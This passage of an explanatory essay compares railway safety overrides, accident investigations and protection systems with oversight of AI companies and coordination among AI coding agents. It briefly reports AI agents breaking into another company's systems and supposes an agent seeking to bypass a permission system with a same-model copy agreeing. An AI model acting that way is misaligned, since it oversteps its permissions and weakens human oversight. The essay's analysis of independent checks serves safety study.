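Confidence in automatic braking had also reduced the protection against an overrun. The overlap beyond the marker was 81 metres instead of the usual 180. Network Rail's project had obtained an exemption in 2009 by arguing that ETCS would supervise trains constantly and prevent them from going further. Part of the 81 metres was there only to allow for errors in the train's estimated position.

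Because of the same confidence, the project did not have to study each stopping point in detail. A single seven-page assessment covered all the Cambrian lines. Under the maximum rate it quoted, trains could exceed their speed or distance limits no more than twice in every billion hours of running. Reliable electronics cannot ensure that rate when the rails are slippery. A study of Talerddig would have had to consider that the stopping point was followed by a steep descent, a single line and track that Network Rail already listed as having a high risk of poor grip. It might have led to a longer overlap or a slower approach. Under the current industry standard, issued in March 2025, automatic protection alone no longer justifies such a simple assessment.

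That end of the loop had trap points, which derail a runaway train before it reaches another line, from 1968 until 1986. But derailing a passenger train is itself dangerous, and British railways now generally use trap points only where trains leave depots, yards and sidings at low speed. RAIB found that Talerddig did not meet the conditions for them.

Nothing stopped the eastbound train either. ETCS did not withdraw its authority to proceed, because the westbound train had not yet entered the stretch that the authority covered. The westbound driver had made an ordinary radio call. An emergency call would have required every driver who heard it to stop. The westbound driver sounded calm and said the train was sliding and would probably pass the marker. The signaller did not realise the westbound train was still moving, and told the eastbound driver to carry on to the next marker.

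RAIB has recommended that Network Rail consider having future systems order nearby trains to stop as soon as one train's emergency brake comes on automatically. At Talerddig, that order would have gone out about two minutes before the collision. The trains would still have collided, because the westbound one could not stop on the hill, but the impact would have been less violent.

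## What happens when staff must work without the protection?

Signalling equipment breaks down, and tracks need repair. If trains could run only while all their protection worked, one broken track circuit could close a line for hours. Every railway therefore has rules for moving trains without some of the usual protection, a practice engineers call degraded working. These rules often let staff override the equipment and move a train that it would hold. Staff must then do the equipment's job themselves, usually in a hurry and with little practice.

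### A person in place of the token

Suppose a rail breaks on the eastbound track between Westham and Eastham. Until engineers replace it, trains in both directions use the westbound track, an arrangement that British railways call single-line working. The signals on that track face only westbound trains, so they cannot stop an eastbound train from meeting a westbound one head-on.

The railway appoints a pilot, a named person who must authorise every train that uses the line. The pilot takes the place of the token, and the method works much like staff and ticket. Say two eastbound trains are waiting at Westham and a westbound train is waiting at Eastham.

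1. The pilot tells the first eastbound driver which track to use, where the train will cross over and back, and what to do at level crossings. The pilot then hands the driver a ticket, and the train leaves.
2. When the line is ready for another train, the pilot gives the second driver a ticket and rides with that train.
3. At Eastham the driver writes "cancelled" on the ticket and gives it back. The pilot gets off and can now authorise the westbound train.

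The pilot always rides on the last train in each direction, as the staff did. So when the pilot reaches Eastham, every eastbound train must have arrived, and nobody has to remember which trains are on the line.

The method is slow. Eastbound trains, which have no signals, may not exceed 50 miles an hour. If the pilot is at the opposite end of the line from the next train, he or she has to walk there or go by road. Nothing physically stops a driver who leaves without permission. To keep trains travelling in the same direction apart, the railway may divide the line into shorter sections by posting people with hand signals along it.

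### The timetable at Warngau

On 8 June 1975 two trains collided head-on between Warngau and Schaftlach, in southern Germany, killing 41 people. The signallers at the two stations relied on the telephone, and each was supposed to send a train onto the single line only after the other had agreed to take it.

It was the second day of the summer timetable, and both trains were on time. The timetable had them passing each other between the stations, where there was only one track. Nobody noticed this on the first day, because no train had left Schaftlach for Warngau at that time.

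The telephone call should have made the mistake harmless. But each signaller's timetable showed his own train due to leave, and both trains left. A court later convicted the two signallers and the man who drew up the timetable.

Neither signaller was authorised to send a train without the other's agreement, but no equipment held the trains if the two misunderstood each other. The drivers had not heard the call, so they could not tell that the agreement had failed. A pilot could have ridden on only one of the trains.

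### The substitute signal at Bad Aibling

Another head-on collision happened less than 20 miles from Warngau on 9 February 2016, on the single line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor. Eleven people died at the time and a twelfth two months later. This line had a working interlocking. *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), by Germany's rail accident investigators, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, describes what happened.

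One signaller, based at Bad Aibling, controlled both that station and Kolbermoor. An eastbound and a westbound train were due to pass at Kolbermoor at about 6.45 a.m. The signaller thought they would pass at Bad Aibling, so he set a route for the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor. He had spent much of the previous half hour playing a game on his phone. When he realised that the trains were due to pass at Kolbermoor, he changed the eastbound train's platform but forgot the route he had set for the westbound train.

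When the signaller tried to clear the signal for the eastbound train, the interlocking kept it at red because the westbound train already had permission to use the line. He assumed the equipment had failed. He tried to reset it by pressing an auxiliary button and the button for the eastbound block signal, but this had no effect. If he had pressed the button for the westbound signal instead, the signal at Kolbermoor would have turned red.

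He then used a substitute signal, a separate light that authorises a driver to pass a red signal. He had to lock the controls for the points first, but the equipment did not check for an opposing train. The driver, following the usual procedure, held down a button to keep the automatic brakes from stopping the train. At the next red signal, the signaller used the substitute signal again. Meanwhile, the westbound train left Kolbermoor on time with a green signal.

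The signaller realised his mistake and made an emergency call about 40 seconds before the collision. His radio had one button for calling trains and another for calling maintenance staff and neighbouring signallers. He pressed the second, so neither driver heard him. In training he had practised calling the trains, but had probably only discussed the other kind of call. The investigators concluded that the right call could have prevented the collision.

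The signaller could override the interlocking without anyone else's consent. The rules still required him to check that the line was clear, but he used a control-panel test that they did not allow in this situation. The test could show only whether a train was on the line. The line was empty because the westbound train was still standing at Kolbermoor, but that train already had permission to enter it.

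The rules also required the signaller to inform his colleague at the next station, who would put a reminder and a block on the controls there. But this signaller controlled the next station too, so there was no colleague to inform.

Other people had only part of the information. The eastbound driver saw the substitute signal and so knew about the override, but not about the other train. The westbound driver saw an ordinary green signal. A counter recorded each use of the substitute signal, but the signaller filled in the accompanying log from memory after the accident.

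The signaller's trial focused on his phone. *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling* (Pachl, 2019), on the investigators' safety recommendations, agrees that the game distracted him but argues that this alone does not explain the accident. The investigators could not determine whether he would have forgotten the route if he had not been playing. They found no sign that he and his colleagues used the substitute signal carelessly. The signallers had used it 12 times in the three months up to the accident, including twice that morning, each time for an understandable reason.

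### The points at Larissa

On 28 February 2023 a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on at Tempi, in northern Greece, killing 57 people. The line had two tracks, but both trains were on the same one. According to *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025), a summary by the Greek investigators EODASAAM, the passenger train left Larissa at 23:05, 48 minutes late, with 352 people on board. The freight train set off towards it at almost the same time, and they collided shortly after 23:18.

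The stationmaster at Larissa could have set the passenger train's route automatically, which would have put all the points in the right position. Instead, he ordered manual operation and forgot one set of points, according to Railway Gazette's report on the investigators' findings. *Learning from the Tempi accident* (Accou, 2025), a presentation on the findings, identifies these as points 118 A and B, which should have been in their "main" position.

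The investigators thought it highly unlikely that the stationmaster had meant to send the train onto the wrong track. Proto Thema's *Tempi read the full EODASAAM report on the tragedy* (2025) quotes their description of a control panel that could confuse an inexperienced stationmaster. Useful information was scattered across the panel, staff switched between different ways of operating the points, and there were no clear written instructions.

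The stationmaster could choose manual operation himself. After that, the main safeguard was his noticing the mistake on the same confusing panel. Nobody noticed it for about 13 minutes. The railway could not rely on someone elsewhere to do so because the line's remote supervision was not fully working.

The passenger train's crew could see which track they were on. But railways sometimes use the opposite track deliberately, as in single-line working, so the crew would not necessarily have realised that anything was wrong. Under the British procedure, a driver sent onto that track without a ticket or a visit from the pilot would have had reason to stop and ask.

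### What a safe override needs

An override should remove only the check that has failed. The signaller at Bad Aibling thought the equipment had not reset properly after an earlier train. Even if he had been right, he would still have needed protection against a train coming the other way. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung suggests disabling the substitute signal whenever an opposing train has a route out of the next station. But if the equipment wrongly registered such a route, trains would have to wait for a slower procedure.

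A railway can also limit what a train does under an override. The investigators found that Germany and Austria were the only European countries that let signallers use a substitute signal freely without also requiring the train to run slowly or on sight (slowly enough to stop short of an obstruction). Pachl reports that since 2018 the first train sent under such an authority in Germany has had to run on sight. At Bad Aibling this would have slowed only the eastbound train, because the westbound one had a green signal. It might have reduced the force of the collision and given the signaller more time to call the drivers, but it would not have made the line safe.

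Limits are easier to follow if workers can see them. Sydney Trains' *NSY 516 Pilot Staff Working* (2018) describes a variant in which a staff shows the limits of the section and either gives the track it covers or refers to a form that does. To change the section, the controller has to cancel the form that set it up and issue a new one.

Someone or something also has to check the decision without relying on the belief behind it. At Warngau two people had to agree, but both used the same faulty timetable. At Bad Aibling the panel test checked the wrong thing. A better check would have been for the signaller to call the westbound driver and confirm that the train was going to wait. Drivers who had to wait at Kolbermoor customarily called him without being asked, and he was expecting such a call. It never came because the driver had a green signal. If the signaller had needed that call before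 using the substitute signal, the eastbound train would have stayed where it was.

The same problem could arise with AI agents. Suppose an agent asks to bypass a permission system because it thinks the system has broken down. A second copy of the same model, given the same error message, may well agree. Asking the agent that holds the disputed permission would be a more independent check.

Before anyone considers an override, it helps to check whether there is a fault at all. Pachl quotes a Swiss rule that if a signal will not clear, the signaller must first assume that they have missed a step or that something on the railway is properly preventing it. They may treat it as a fault only after ruling out both. German railways adopted the same wording in 2018.

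Other people need to know when an override is in force and be able to stop trains if it goes wrong. Under the latest British rules, RSSB's *Single Line Working* (2025), a sign marks the end of the section, and the signaller's agent watches every train that passes the sign in the wrong direction. The agent must be able to make an emergency call if a train does this without authority. At Bad Aibling, arrows on the panel showing which direction had permission might have revealed the mistake to the signaller, but not to anyone outside the room. The investigators also recommended combining the two emergency buttons into one.

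An override and the arrangements made for it both need a definite end. The pilot's tickets are cancelled one by one as trains leave the line. But at Larissa the points seem to have stayed in the position set for an earlier movement, and at Kolbermoor the route remained set after the signaller had abandoned the plan it was set for.

Exemptions for old equipment can outlast their purpose too. In 1984 the German railway's head office told its regional offices to add direction controls, which come with such arrows, to lines like the one at Bad Aibling. It set no deadline and let the offices do the work as money allowed. The line still had no direction controls 32 years later.

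## How did accidents lead to better protection, and why did it take so long?

German railway managers knew for 32 years what equipment was needed on lines like the one at Bad Aibling. Such delays are common in railway history. Inspectors often recommended a remedy decades before every railway adopted it, and legislatures usually required it only after an accident killed many people.

### Armagh

On the morning of 12 June 1889, a Sunday school excursion left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, with about 940 people in 15 vehicles. The line climbed steeply out of the town, and the engine stalled about 200 yards short of the top. The railway's chief clerk, who was on the train, decided to split it so that the engine could take the first five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten.

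The driver could brake the whole train by sucking air out of a pipe that ran along it. When the crew disconnected the pipe, air entered it and the brakes on the rear ten vehicles came off. Only a handbrake in the last vehicle and some stones under the wheels held them. As the front part of the train started, it rolled back slightly and bumped the rear vehicles, which ran away down the hill.

The Great Northern Railway of Ireland still separated trains on this line by time. The next train had left Armagh after the required 20 minutes and was climbing towards the runaway coaches. The coaches had travelled about a mile and a half when they hit it, killing eighty people.

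Major-General Hutchinson, who investigated for the Board of Trade, concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the accident. In that design, suction holds the brakes off, so a broken or disconnected pipe applies them. It is fail-safe for the same reason as a track circuit. Hutchinson had recommended automatic brakes to the same company in 1878, after two parts of another train separated and collided. The company replied that it was only trying out its existing brake, but it was still using that brake in 1889.

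Block working would have kept the second train at Armagh, because nobody could have reported the excursion clear of the section. The coaches would still have run back towards the station, and interlocking had nothing to do with the accident. Yet the Regulation of Railways Act, passed into law 79 days later, empowered the Board of Trade to require automatic brakes, block working and interlocking on passenger railways. Parliament had adopted measures that the Board's inspectors had been urging on the companies for years.

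### Why the companies had waited

Until then the inspectors could investigate accidents and publish what they found, but they could not order a company to re-equip an existing line. Many companies re-equipped their lines anyway. Block working, which covered less than half of British lines in 1872, had spread to most main lines by 1889, though the Great Northern of Ireland used it on only 23 of its 518 miles. Brakes also varied. In England, 18 per cent of passenger vehicles had no brake that the driver could apply along the whole train, and another 22 per cent had one that was not automatic. In all of Ireland, one engine and six vehicles had automatic brakes.

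Companies objected that block working was expensive, because it needed signal boxes, instruments and staff all along a line, and that it caused delays, because it limited how closely trains could follow one another. Some managers also feared that drivers would become careless if they relied on equipment. In the debate on the bill, the MP John Brunner welcomed public pressure on the companies, but argued that passengers and staff would be safer if Parliament left the choice of equipment to those who understood it best. His worry was reasonable, since a law can lock in a poor design, but the Great Northern's managers had ignored expert advice on the choice of equipment for 11 years.

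The bill nearly failed for lack of parliamentary time. To save it, ministers dropped a proposal for safer couplings, which would have protected the men who joined and separated wagons. Those men died one or two at a time, which created less pressure than 80 deaths in one morning.

The historian Jack Simmons judged that serious accidents caused by inadequate brakes ceased in Britain once the companies had complied.

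### Chatsworth

The United States went through a similar sequence more than a century later. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages, the last of them 22 seconds before the collision. The signals worked, but there was no equipment to automatically stop a train that passed a red one.

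The NTSB had been recommending equipment to prevent such accidents since a 1969 collision in Connecticut. Within five weeks of Chatsworth, a new federal law required railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous cargoes. This equipment brakes a train before it passes the point it has permission to reach, goes dangerously fast, enters track where people are working or runs over points in the wrong position.

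The requirement was expensive for the number of deaths it would prevent. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates American railways, estimated that the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years, about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. Congress had already required the system, so the regulator could not reject it on those grounds.

The railways missed the deadline. Locomotives often run on other companies' tracks, so dozens of railways needed equipment that worked together. They also had to find radio frequencies, and another federal agency held up thousands of radio masts while it reviewed their effects on historic and tribal sites. In 2015 several companies warned that they would stop running trains on the affected lines when the deadline passed. Congress extended it to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress.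 By December 2020 the system was working on all the required lines, about 57,500 miles.

People died during the delay. In May 2015 a passenger train took a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit, and derailed, killing eight. The railway had not yet switched on positive train control there, and the NTSB concluded that the system would have prevented the accident.

### What Britain would pay to prevent a death

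Britain considered the same question in the 1990s and chose a cheaper system. The inquiry into the Clapham Junction accident had recommended automatic train protection across the network, even though no driver at Clapham had passed a red signal. British Rail tried it on two routes out of London, then estimated that fitting it everywhere would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, several times what the railway would normally spend. The government accepted this reasoning in 1995. The industry instead developed TPWS, which brakes trains only at chosen places. Regulations made in August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, required railways to fit it by the start of 2004.

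Installing a cheaper protection system can make a better one harder to justify. In an invented example, full protection costs £600 million and would prevent 40 deaths over its lifetime, or £15 million per death prevented. A simpler system costs £300 million and would prevent 28 of those deaths, at about £11 million each. Once the railway has the simpler system, full protection can prevent only another 12. Even if upgrading costs just £300 million, that is £25 million for each further death prevented.

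Defenders of Britain's choice could argue that the same money would save more lives elsewhere, such as at level crossings or on roads. If expensive equipment raised fares or led to fewer trains, some passengers would switch to driving, which is more dangerous. Railways could also fit TPWS within a few years.

One objection is to the estimate of deaths. A few large accidents cause most of the deaths that train protection prevents, so a forecast based on recent years depends heavily on whether those years included one. In the invented example, one more accident as bad as Ladbroke Grove, which killed 31 people, would raise the total from 40 deaths to 71 and cut the cost per death prevented from £15 million to about £8.5 million.

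Another objection is that other things matter besides the number of deaths. Passengers cannot protect themselves from a driver's mistake, and an accident that kills dozens of people damages confidence in the whole railway. Lord Cullen and the engineer and lawyer John Uff held a joint inquiry into train protection. In 2001 they recommended the full European system for fast lines, even though they accepted that it would cost far more per life saved than the usual limits allowed.

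The first objection could mean that £14 million is too high by a factor of two, but the corrected figure would probably still be more than the railway normally spent. Judged on deaths alone, the cheaper system was therefore a defensible choice, but the slow pace is harder to defend. From 1989 to 1999, at least seven fatal collisions happened after drivers passed red signals, killing 55 people. Seven of those people died at Southall in 1997, where the express had full automatic protection on board but it was switched off.

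### How an investigation leads to a change

Until 2005, the inspectors who regulated Britain's railways also investigated many railway accidents. Cullen recommended a separate body, because a regulator investigating an accident may have to examine its own decisions. That body, RAIB, began work in October 2005. It is independent of the train companies, Network Rail and the regulator, ORR.

By law, RAIB's inspectors may enter railway property, take away evidence and require people to answer questions. They look for causes and do not decide who is to blame or legally liable. The police and ORR can investigate that separately, but RAIB does not normally give them its witness statements. This should make it easier for staff to admit a mistake. At Park Hall, by contrast, the inspector suspected that at least one signaller was hiding something.

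RAIB sends a draft of its report to the people and companies involved so that they can correct errors, but they cannot stop it from publishing. It addresses most of its recommendations to ORR, which must ensure that the right organisation considers each one, then report back on what that organisation did or why it did nothing. RAIB cannot order anyone to act, but ORR can take enforcement action where safety law requires a change.

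Following up a recommendation can take years. In 2024 ORR was still writing to RAIB about the recommendations that followed the loss of speed limits on the Cambrian lines in 2017. The letters at least leave a public record of what still has to be done. There was less pressure to follow up before Ladbroke Grove, when Railtrack failed to act on the findings of two earlier inquiries.

### How much of the improvement came from signalling

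Andrew Evans, who studies transport safety at Imperial College London, analysed fatal collisions and derailments on European railways from 1980 to 2009. He estimated that the number of these accidents per kilometre travelled by trains fell by 6.3 per cent a year, which halves it about every 11 years. By 2009 there were about 1.35 accidents for every billion kilometres. The average number of deaths per accident, about four, showed no clear change.

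Evans's count includes only accidents that killed someone, so it could have fallen because stronger carriages made accidents easier to survive, as well as because railways prevented more of them. Better track, brakes and training also improved safety over the same period, and the overall trend does not separate their effects from those of signalling.

In Britain, the risk of a fatal collision caused by a train passing a red signal almost certainly fell a great deal after 1999. Nobody died in such a collision between Ladbroke Grove in 1999 and Talerddig in 2024. Ten people died when two trains collided at Great Heck in 2001, but one of the trains had already derailed after hitting a Land Rover on the track. If fatal red-signal collisions had continued at their 1989 to 1999 rate, there would have been about 16 in those 25 years. Even at a quarter of that rate, the chance of having none would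 have been only about 2 per cent.

TPWS probably accounts for much of the improvement, because it acts directly on the kind of accident that disappeared. But in the same years railways also made signals easier to see, changed how they trained drivers and scrapped old carriages that crushed easily. No railway made all these other changes without TPWS, so nobody can say exactly how much TPWS contributed.

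### Who may investigate an AI company

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them, but by agreement rather than because a law requires it. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. In September, OpenAI's chief executive and the rival company Anthropic promised evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic gave this access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some safety information because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators are supposed to see that information and publish their conclusions about it. Six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access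 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the categories include customer data and the design of Anthropic's models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

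OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the conditions. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. It takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

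| | RAIB on British railways | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | Law | Agreement | Agreement; OpenAI approves each person |
| Access to evidence | Inspectors can demand it | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Companies cannot stop it | Company cannot veto it | Evaluator controls the report, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
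| Redaction | RAIB decides | Company can require it in set categories | Company can request it for non-public information |
| Power to order a remedy | ORR, under safety law | None for METR | None for Transluce, which can raise concerns with a board committee |

OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods, which can delay publication.

The restrictions on talking to staff may matter as much as those on documents. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal chat. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot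 publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Under such terms, an inspector at Abermule might have had trouble reporting that a 17-year-old porter regularly used the tablet instruments. Pringle learned this by questioning junior staff, and the stationmaster disputed it. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

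Two METR reports from November show what evaluators can achieve when a company agrees to give them access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement.

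Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For both reports, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories in its October announcement. The chair of a House of Commons committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

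Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Railways are different, because a rival gains little by learning how a sander failed. A public investigator might well keep the same details secret, but here the company under examination decides what to withhold.

Even a complete report would not oblige either company to change anything. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The right to publish without a veto makes it embarrassing for Anthropic to ignore a finding, but it does not resolve that objection. Transluce can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. That committee is independent of the executives but is still part of OpenAI's governance.

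The evaluators are in a weaker position than the Board of Trade's inspectors were before 1889. Those inspectors could not make the Great Northern change its brakes either, but after an accident they had a legal right to enter the railway and question its staff. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators. According to EconoTimes, its subjects include funding, access and independence.

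## Do locks work when the parties are AI agents?

Preventing AI agents from damaging each other's work requires something that acts while they are running, and ordinary software usually uses locks for this. A program typically holds a lock for a few milliseconds and releases it because a programmer wrote an instruction to do so. An AI agent may hold a lock for minutes while it reasons between two actions, and it may not release the lock at all.

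### The renamed function

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on teams of agents, gives an example that shows what a lock would have to do. In a slightly extended version of it, two coding agents share a project. Agent A is writing a feature in main.py that will call "price", a function in utils.py. Agent B is tidying up utils.py.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
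| 10:00 | Reads utils.py and finds "price" | |
| 10:01 | Works out the new feature | Searches the project for calls to "price" and finds none |
| 10:02 | Still working | Renames the function "net_price" |
| 10:04 | Writes main.py, which calls "price" | |

The program now fails, because main.py calls a function that no longer exists. Agent A acted on a stale read of utils.py, and agent B's search went out of date when A wrote main.py. If either agent had finished before the other began, the program would have worked. Database engineers would say this result is not serializable, meaning that the agents could not have produced it by working one at a time, in any order.

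A lock prevents the failure if agent A takes it before reading utils.py and holds it until finishing main.py. Agent B then has to wait, so when it searches, it finds A's call and updates it. Locking each file only while an agent writes to it would not help, because the two agents wrote to different files.

Many systems therefore have two kinds of lock. Several parties can hold a shared lock on a file to read it, but only one can hold an exclusive lock to change it. This lets parties read at the same time, but it makes deadlock more likely. Suppose both agents hold shared locks on utils.py and each then asks for the exclusive lock. Each has to wait for the other to release its shared lock, so neither can continue.

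The main alternative is optimistic concurrency control, in which no agent waits. Each file has a version number that rises with every change. An agent reads files and does its work, and the system accepts the result only if nothing the agent read has changed since. Suppose agent A read utils.py at version 7. By 10:04 the file is at version 8, so the system rejects A's new main.py, and A has to read utils.py again and redo the work. The system must check the versions and write the result in one indivisible step, for the reason Dijkstra gave.

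Yang and colleagues point out that long reasoning times make both methods inefficient. If 20 agents need the same file and each holds the lock for five minutes, the last one waits 95 minutes, compared with 95 milliseconds if each held it for five milliseconds.

Under optimistic control, the longer an agent reasons, the more time other agents have to change the file. If they change it at random moments, on average once every ten minutes, an agent that reasons for five minutes has a 39 per cent chance of having to start again and needs about 1.6 attempts on average. If they change it every two minutes on average, the chance rises to 92 per cent and the average to about 12 attempts.

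### Cursor's twenty agents

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, described its attempts to run hundreds of agents on one software project. In the first version, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to keep two agents from claiming the same task.

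Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or wrote to the file without taking the lock. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a fuller account from early 2026, adds that more prompting did not help. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

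Better software could have fixed some of these problems. The lock depended on each agent choosing to use it, much as the tablet at Abermule depended on somebody reading it. A program outside the agents could have refused any write made without the lock, and released the lock when the agent holding it crashed. But the agents would still have queued, because they all needed the same file.

Cursor next tried optimistic control, which Lin found simpler and more robust. But like locking, it didn't determine which agent should do what. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

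The company then gave the agents different roles. Planners divided up the project and wrote tasks. Each worker carried out one task on its own copy of the code and sent back the result, without communicating with the others. Lin writes that separating the roles "solved most of our coordination problems". Hundreds of workers spent about a week building a web browser of more than a million lines of code. Cursor expected the browser to have faults and did not intend it for outside use.

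Cursor also removed two controls. One was an "integrator" agent that checked all the work before it joined the main copy. Cursor removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for its checks. The other was a rule that every change had to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a final clean-up before release. This is reasonable for a browser that nobody uses yet, but not for a live booking service.

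In January 2026 the company said that workers could resolve merge conflicts, which arise when two agents have changed the same part of a file, but by August it had changed its mind. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that workers are bad at this and tend either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves the conflicts. Planners record design decisions in shared documents. When a file grows so large that agents keep colliding in it, the system blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up, which is in effect a lock that agents cannot forget or ignore.

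Cursor compared the old and new versions by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual, with the same models and the same amount of time. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and Cursor paused it. The new version had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file and produced 7,771 conflicts there, while the worst file in the new run had 47 conflicts.

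These figures suggest that arranging work so that agents rarely meet can remove most conflicts. But Cursor changed many things between the two versions, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered most. The company was also reporting on its own product.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Locks worked better in an experiment at Anthropic in February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

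The agents had no planner and couldn't message each other. Each worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software Git accepted one claim and forced the other agent to choose again. When an agent finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and deleted the text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could usually resolve them.

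Two differences from Cursor's first design probably helped. Each task had its own lock, so agents did not have to queue for a single one. Git also rejected the second claim to a task, so the system did not rely on the slower agent noticing that the task was taken.

This arrangement stopped working when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could pick a different one of hundreds of separate failing tests, but the kernel was a single large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team did no better than one agent. The lock covered only the name of a task, so it did not stop agents from changing the same code.

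Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. Afterwards the agents still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

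Other limits came more from the model's ability than from coordination. New features often broke old ones, the compiled programs ran slowly, and the compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Newer models may well do better on all three, but they would not make one large task easier to divide among agents.

### The same tasks with and without sub-agents

Neither Cursor nor Carlini measured how a single agent would have done on the same work. Li, Li and colleagues published such a comparison in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (October 2026). They gave 354 programming tasks to OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). Each product attempted every task once with permission to start sub-agents and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs.

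On the 28 longest tasks, sub-agents raised the number that Claude Code fully solved from two to six, but on 100 short bug fixes they lowered its score from 83 to 59. Codex solved 71 of the short tasks with or without sub-agents. Runs with sub-agents processed 1.41 to 3.31 times as much text, which model providers charge for, and took longer on average.

Annotators then read all the runs with sub-agents and found 804 instances of poor coordination, of which 33.2 per cent involved shared files or merging. Just over half of those were overwrites. Locks or version checks might have prevented this part.

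Most of the rest came from dividing the work badly or from poor timing. In one run, liveness failed although no agent held a lock. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing DNA sequences. The main agent gave 22 commands to 20 sub-agents and then waited for all of them to finish. Only two had finished when time ran out, and the main agent never checked or combined their work. The result passed 92 of 440 tests.

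### Five agents and five forks

Deadlock is easier to study in an artificial setting. In a puzzle that goes back to Dijkstra, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both forks beside them to eat. A fork is like a lock because only one philosopher can hold it at a time. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each waits for a fork that a neighbour is holding, and nobody eats.

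In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five copies of the same model played the philosophers. At each of up to 30 steps, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. In one version all five chose at once, without seeing each other's choices, and in the other they took turns.

| Model | Trials of each kind | Deadlock when choosing at once | Deadlock when taking turns |
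|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 30 | 13% | 0% |

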